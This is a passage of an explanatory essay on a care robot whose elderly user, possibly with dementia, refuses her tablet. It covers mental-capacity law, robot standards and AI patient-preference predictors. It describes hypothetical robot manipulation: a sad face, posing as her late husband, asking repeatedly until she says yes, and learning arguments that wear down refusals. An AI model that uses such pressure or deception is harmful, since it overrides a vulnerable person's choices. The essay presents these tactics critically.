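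The 2026 regulation widens a separate exception, so more developers and professional users of AI may now process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and they follow strict safeguards. A robot maker might use this exception to check whether its software misreads older people's movements, but not to learn which arguments make them give in after refusing.

### Robot standards

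ISO 13482, the 2014 safety standard that offers little guidance on refusals, was still current in June 2026. Its replacement, ISO's *Robotics*, was awaiting approval. The draft covers service robots in homes and businesses but still leaves out medical applications. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home robot safety is all about relationships* (2026), the South Korean policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee objects that the draft deals with identifying hazards and assessing risks but sets no limits or test methods for the complexities of people and robots working together.

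The British standard BS 8611 is more relevant because it covers ethical hazards, including psychological and social ones. The current edition, from 2023, advises designers and managers on reducing these hazards throughout a robot's life. The standard is voluntary. The 2016 edition advised that robots should not be capable of deception and that a human must always be responsible for what a robot does, according to IBTimes UK's *British Standards Institution releases official robot guidelines aimed at keeping humans safe*. A designer who took that advice would give up NIKA's sad face and have to name the person responsible for a third reminder or a message to the woman's daughter.

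## When the user's capacity to decide is in doubt

Suppose the woman who refuses her tablet has moderate dementia. She recognises her daughter and enjoys the evening news, but she sometimes forgets what the tablet is for, and some nights she looks for her husband, who died years ago. The case for accepting her refusal depended on her being competent to decide, and the diagnosis alone doesn't settle whether she still is.

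### Capacity for one decision at a time

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* defines capacity in relation to a particular decision at a particular time. The woman may be able to choose her supper but not decide whether to sell her house, and she may be able to decide about the tablet in the morning but not in the evening. The Act presumes she has capacity. In court, anyone who claims she lacks it must show that, more likely than not, an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain leaves her unable to make this decision.

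A user is unable to make a decision if she lacks any one of four abilities. A robot could observe something relevant to each of these abilities, but it could also misjudge them.

| Ability | What a robot could observe | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the relevant information | Whether she can explain what the tablet is for | She may understand but be unable to find the words |
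| Retaining it | Whether she still knows a minute later | She needs to remember it only long enough to decide, so forgetting by breakfast doesn't count |
| Using or weighing it | Whether she gives a relevant reason, such as dizziness | She may have a reason and not mention it |
| Communicating a decision | Whether she answers in words or pushes the tablet away | The software may miss or misread a gesture |

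Before anyone treats her as unable to decide, they must take all practicable steps to help her decide. A robot could do this well by explaining the tablet in short sentences, showing her a picture and offering the tablet when she is usually most alert.

The Act also says that incapacity isn't shown merely by an unwise decision, a person's age, or a condition or behaviour that might lead others to make unjustified assumptions about her. If a user with dementia turns down a useful tablet, that is therefore a reason to look more closely at her capacity, but it doesn't prove that she lacks it.

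### Whether a robot may assess capacity

*Medical Decision-Making Capacity in Early-Stage Alzheimer Patients* notes that doctors have no standard procedure for assessing capacity, so the result can depend heavily on which doctor a patient sees. Software is appealing because it would at least ask everyone the same questions. *Ethical considerations for the use of artificial intelligence in medical decision making* considers AI as an aid to the clinicians who assess capacity, which is a more modest role than judging a user at home with no clinician present.

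Much of the recent research on automated assessment measures cognition instead. *The Potential of Automated Assessment of Cognitive Function Using Non-Neuroimaging Data* reviews tools that could automate tests doctors now do by hand, and *Humanoid robots for psychological assessment in mild cognitive impairment* discusses robots for a similar purpose. A doctor might learn from such tools that the woman's memory has worsened, but not whether she can decide about this tablet. She might not know what month it is but still understand that the tablet makes her dizzy and that she could fall. Another user might pass a memory test but refuse her tablet because she is convinced that the robot is poisoning her.

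A robot could easily make the mistake of checking capacity only when the user refuses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that robots offer a tablet to 100 users with moderate dementia, of whom 40 lack the capacity to decide about it that evening. If 15% of those 40 refuse and 10% of the other 60 do, six people refuse in each group, so half the refusals come from people who are entitled to refuse. The other 34 who lack capacity accept, and a robot that checks only refusals misses all of them, even though the tablet may be making some of them ill.

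The law also assumes that a human being makes the judgement. The Act protects a person who provides care without valid consent if she has first taken reasonable steps to establish whether the patient lacks capacity. When she acts, she must also reasonably believe that the patient lacks capacity and that the care is in the patient's best interests. A daughter who set the robot to "insist" in January can hardly have a reasonable belief about her mother's state of mind on an evening in June. The mother couldn't appoint the robot to decide for her either, because an attorney for health and welfare decisions must be an individual aged 18 or over.

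It makes more sense for the robot to collect observations and leave the judgement to somebody qualified. While the woman was clearly competent, the robot needed her permission to tell her nurse about refusals. If she now seems confused about the tablet on several evenings, the robot has good reason to tell the nurse, because somebody has to find out whether she can still decide. The message should describe what happened, for example that on four evenings out of six she said she had already taken the tablet when she hadn't. It should not say that she "lacks capacity". *Artificial intelligence in dementia care* points out that people with dementia may come to depend on others to interpret and act on what software reports, and a worried relative could easily take that label as settled.

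### Best interests, or will and preferences

If somebody reasonably concludes that the woman can't decide, the Act requires a decision in her best interests, which may differ from what her doctor would recommend. Whoever decides must consider whether she is likely to regain capacity and help her take part. They must take account of her past and present wishes and feelings, the beliefs and values that would have influenced her, and, where practicable, the views of those who care for her. They must also consider whether something less restrictive would work as well, such as a different tablet or a morning dose.

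The Act sets further conditions for restraint, which includes threatening force to make a person do something she resists. Restraint must be necessary to prevent harm to her, and proportionate to how likely and how serious the harm is. If a year of tablets lowers the chance of a stroke by one percentage point, as in the earlier example, one evening's tablet has about a 1 in 36,500 chance of preventing one. It is hard to see how forcing her to take it could be proportionate.

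In its general comment on Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, the committee that monitors the Convention called on countries to stop making decisions in people's "best interests" (United Nations, 2014). If nobody can establish what a person wants, even after significant efforts, others should instead act on the best interpretation of that person's "will and preferences".

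The two standards often lead to the same answer, because a best-interests decision has to take her wishes into account. They give different answers when her wishes are clear but the person deciding thinks they are mistaken. Under the Act, a doctor could acknowledge that she hates the tablet and still conclude that she should take it for her own good. Under the committee's standard, her wishes would determine the decision, as they do for other adults.

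The woman may have two incompatible wishes. She has always wanted to avoid a stroke, but she doesn't want the tablet. Skowron (2019), in *Giving substance to 'the best interpretation of will and preferences'*, observes that the committee gave little guidance on what makes an interpretation the best one, and that the best interpretation isn't simply the most accurate one. An accurate account of her wishes would include both, and somebody would still have to choose between them.

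The Convention also requires safeguards against conflicts of interest and undue influence. A robot owned by an insurer that hopes to reduce missed medicines might not meet that requirement, whichever standard applies.

### Accepting the robot itself

The attitude of a person who lacks the legal capacity to make a decision can still count. In 2026 the UK Supreme Court overruled its 2014 judgment in Cheshire West, which had set the test for when care arrangements deprive someone of liberty. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* (2026) quotes the court's new reasoning. If someone without legal capacity has a basic understanding of how she lives and shows that she accepts it, a court should respect her opinion when it considers whether she has lost her liberty. If there is serious doubt about her feelings, nobody should infer that she consents.

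The ruling covers living arrangements, not medicines, but similar reasoning applies to whether the woman should have a robot at all. She may be unable to follow an explanation of what it does with her data but still show clearly whether she likes having it around. If she turns it to face the wall every morning, her carers should take that to mean she doesn't want it. The reasoning could also weaken her protection, because people may mistake resignation for acceptance, and the judges noted that carers can overuse or misuse electronic monitoring even in a private home.

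*Ethical implications in using robots among older adults living with dementia* (Deusdad, 2024) reviews research on social and companion robots such as PARO, which resembles a baby seal. The robots have helped with loneliness and isolation. However, Deusdad found no follow-up of the ethical consequences after the projects ended. The paper's list of concerns includes difficulty in telling reality from imagination.

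If the woman takes the robot for her husband, she may swallow the tablet to please him. The robot would record an ordinary acceptance, although she might have refused it from a machine. Contradicting her every time could be cruel, but the robot should at least not answer to her husband's name to get her to agree.

### Predicting what she would have chosen

People who decide for someone else often try to choose as that person would have chosen, which ethicists call substituted judgment. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites a systematic review in which relatives and other surrogates misjudged about a third of a person's choices in hypothetical medical situations.

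In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor" to improve on this. Researchers would ask many people about their backgrounds, values and experiences, and which treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would relate those characteristics to the choices, then estimate what a particular incapacitated patient would most likely want. Rid and Wendler described three uses for the estimate: informing a discussion between doctors and relatives, serving as a weak default that applies unless a relative objects, or serving as a strong default that applies unless there is a compelling reason to think it contradicts the patient's values.

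Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend a more personal version. Developers would further train a large language model on material by or about the patient, such as her emails, medical records and interview answers, so that its answers resembled hers. Earp and colleagues hadn't yet completed and tested a detailed prototype. Ideally the patient would agree to the use of her data while she still could, and the model could run on a local computer so that her data never left it. A care robot that had talked with her for years would hold a lot of suitable material, though she may not have expected anyone to use what she told it this way.

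Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built the first predictor of this general kind to use machine learning. They used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older Europeans to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The first model used only demographic facts, the second used information likely to be in medical records, and the third also used richer information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' own partners. The highest accuracy was 70.6%.

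General-purpose models reach similar figures. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-4, a 2023 model, samples of people's answers and had it predict other answers. It was right 70.5% of the time in one experiment and 69.9% in another. In a third, its accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten, then levelled off. Outside medicine, Earp and colleagues cite a model personalised with interviews that predicted people's attitudes and values about 85% as accurately as people repeated their own answers two weeks later.

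The medical predictors are about as good as relatives, or slightly better. If relatives are right two-thirds of the time, a predictor with 70.6% accuracy gets about four more cases in a hundred right. Two-thirds is clearly better than chance on a yes-or-no question, although *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* says that relatives do no better than chance, which would make the gain much larger.

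A predictor can also reach 70% accuracy without using any information about the individual. If 70 people in 100 want a treatment, software that always predicts "yes" is right 70% of the time and wrong about all 30 who don't want it. According to Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, GPT-4's figure of about 70% came from data in which people had similar preferences, and it was still unclear whether such models could predict the choices of people whose preferences differ. Demographic facts may not help much, since they explained little of the variation in the British survey of health values. Starke and colleagues' third model used more personal information, yet it did no better than 70.6%. It didn't use letters or conversations, so it doesn't test what Earp and colleagues propose.

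These studies also did not test decisions about taking a daily tablet. For those decisions, the robot may have a record of what the woman did every evening for years while she was competent, perhaps with her reasons, which would be a better guide than a prediction.

### Would a correct prediction be her decision?

Critics object that even if a predictor correctly calculates that the woman would have taken the tablet, she still hasn't decided anything. Funer and Hempeler, drawing on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, compare a prediction with an advance directive, a document in which someone sets out how she wants others to treat her if she loses capacity. Writing a directive is a decision, whereas a prediction is only evidence of what she would have decided. They therefore rank her explicit instructions above any inference about her wishes, and inferences above a judgement of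 her best interests.

A related objection is that the model's prediction may not rest on her own reasons. The model may predict that she would take the tablet from the choices of most married women of her age and education, while her own reason may have been that she watched her mother live for six years after a stroke. Critics say that respecting her means acting on reasons she would recognise as her own, and she might have been insulted to learn that the prediction took her education into account.

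Earp and colleagues accept that respecting someone's autonomy takes more than satisfying her preferences, but think such respect comes in degrees. The patient can't decide now, so the realistic alternative to the software is a relative who is also guessing, or a doctor who has never met her. They also argue that knowing whether a grandfather wants treatment in a given situation is useful even if nobody knows why. Rid and Wendler add that many patients say they would want others to use a predictor, so using one for those patients follows their wishes about how others should decide.

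These replies justify consulting a predictor, but they don't make its answer her choice. Reasons are also more useful in practice than these replies suggest. If the woman took the tablet for years because she feared a stroke, and it now makes her fall, her reason helps to show what she would say about the change, while a correlation between marriage and tablet-taking doesn't.

The personalised version is meant to answer the objection about reasons, since it could point to a letter in which she described her mother's illness. But Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that if such a letter exists, people can read it themselves, in context. If it doesn't, the model can at best give what people in general prefer, in language that sounds convincingly like hers. The first point is slightly overstated, because a daughter may never find one relevant letter among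 twenty thousand emails. Software could usefully find it and show it to her without imitating her mother's voice. The second point is more serious for a care robot, since a relative might find it very hard to contradict a machine that talks like the woman she remembers.

The best answer to the autonomy objection is to ask the woman earlier. Earp and colleagues mention other ethicists' suggestion that a predictor could draft an advance directive for the person to correct and approve while she still had capacity. A robot could do this over several conversations. It might say that, judging by what she has told it, she would want her carers to stop offering the tablet if it ever frightened her, and ask whether that was right. Once she agreed, her carers would have her instruction instead of a forecast. These conversations would also be a good test of the predictor, because she could point out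 its mistakes. After she loses capacity, nobody can check the predictions with her, and even if she recovers, her views may have changed.

### Why other people's choices count for more here

While the woman was competent, there was no good reason to prefer data about other people's preferences to her own answer. If she can no longer decide, has left no instructions and has nobody who knows her well, somebody must still decide whether to continue the prescription. The case for using collective data about a formerly competent adult is strongest in this situation, because what similar people would want is some of the best evidence available. Ignoring it would leave the decision more dependent on the habits of whoever is on duty.

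The claim weakens as evidence about her accumulates. A clear instruction from her displaces the group data, and ten years of taking her tablets conscientiously does so to a lesser extent. The choice of group also remains a problem, because her predicted preference may depend on whether the software compares her with other widows or other former nurses. Predictors estimate what she would have wanted when she was competent, but the robot also has to deal with what she wants this evening.

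### Past values and tonight's refusal

Philosophers disagree about whether a person's earlier wishes or her present ones should prevail. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying the evening news, from critical interests, which concern what makes a person's life as a whole go well by her own standards. He thought that someone with advanced dementia keeps her experiential interests but can no longer form a view about her critical ones. He concluded that the view she formed while competent should govern her care, even if she now seems content with something different.

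Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that people are bad at predicting what life with dementia will be like, and that carers should give priority to the patient in front of them. A review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* provides some evidence for the first point. It found that most patients' preferences about end-of-life care stayed stable, but roughly 30% of patients changed theirs unpredictably.

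Agnieszka Jaworska took a third position in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999). She argued that many people with Alzheimer's disease can still value things, even when they can't work out how to put their values into practice. In her sense, people value something when they think it is worth wanting and that it would be a mistake to stop wanting it, which isn't true of a passing desire. She thought carers should respect the values a person still holds and help the person act on them.

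These arguments usually concern a single serious choice, such as whether to treat a dangerous infection. The robot faces a small choice every evening, which matters particularly for Dworkin's argument. Suppose the woman dreaded a stroke all her life, so that avoiding one is among her critical interests. In the invented example, a stroke reduced well-being by 100 units, and a year of tablets added 1 unit before side effects. If each nightly argument with the robot reduces her well-being by only 0.01 units, a ten-thousandth of the loss from a stroke, a year of arguments takes away 3.65 units, more than the tablets add. Someone who gives her past values great weight could still conclude that the robot shouldn't argue, because one tablet does so little to serve those values.

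Dresser's approach focuses on how the tablet affects her now, including whether she is dizzy or frightened. Jaworska's also distinguishes between kinds of refusal. If the woman says the tablet tastes bitter, her carers can ask for one that doesn't. If she says she nursed people all her life and won't have anybody fussing over her, she is expressing something she still values, and a different flavour won't address it. A robot can record what she says but may well misclassify it, which is another reason to pass on her words instead of a label.

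Her poor memory makes it tempting to have the robot keep asking until she agrees, a problem the philosophical debate doesn't cover. If she forgets each refusal within minutes, the robot can ask again as though for the first time. Suppose she agrees one time in five, independently of her earlier answers. After ten requests, the chance that she has said yes at least once is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. A yes obtained by ignoring every earlier no would be very weak evidence of what she wants. Designers should therefore have the robot count its requests and limit how many it makes in an evening.

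Under a reasonable arrangement, the robot would explain the tablet once, offer it again later if she seemed tired or distracted, and then stop for the evening. It would never hide the tablet in her food or threaten to withhold anything. If she refused for a week, or seemed frightened, the robot would tell the nurse, who could assess her capacity, consult her daughter and look for any instructions she had left. The doctor might change the dose, or decide that the tablet is no longer worth prescribing if she fights it every night.
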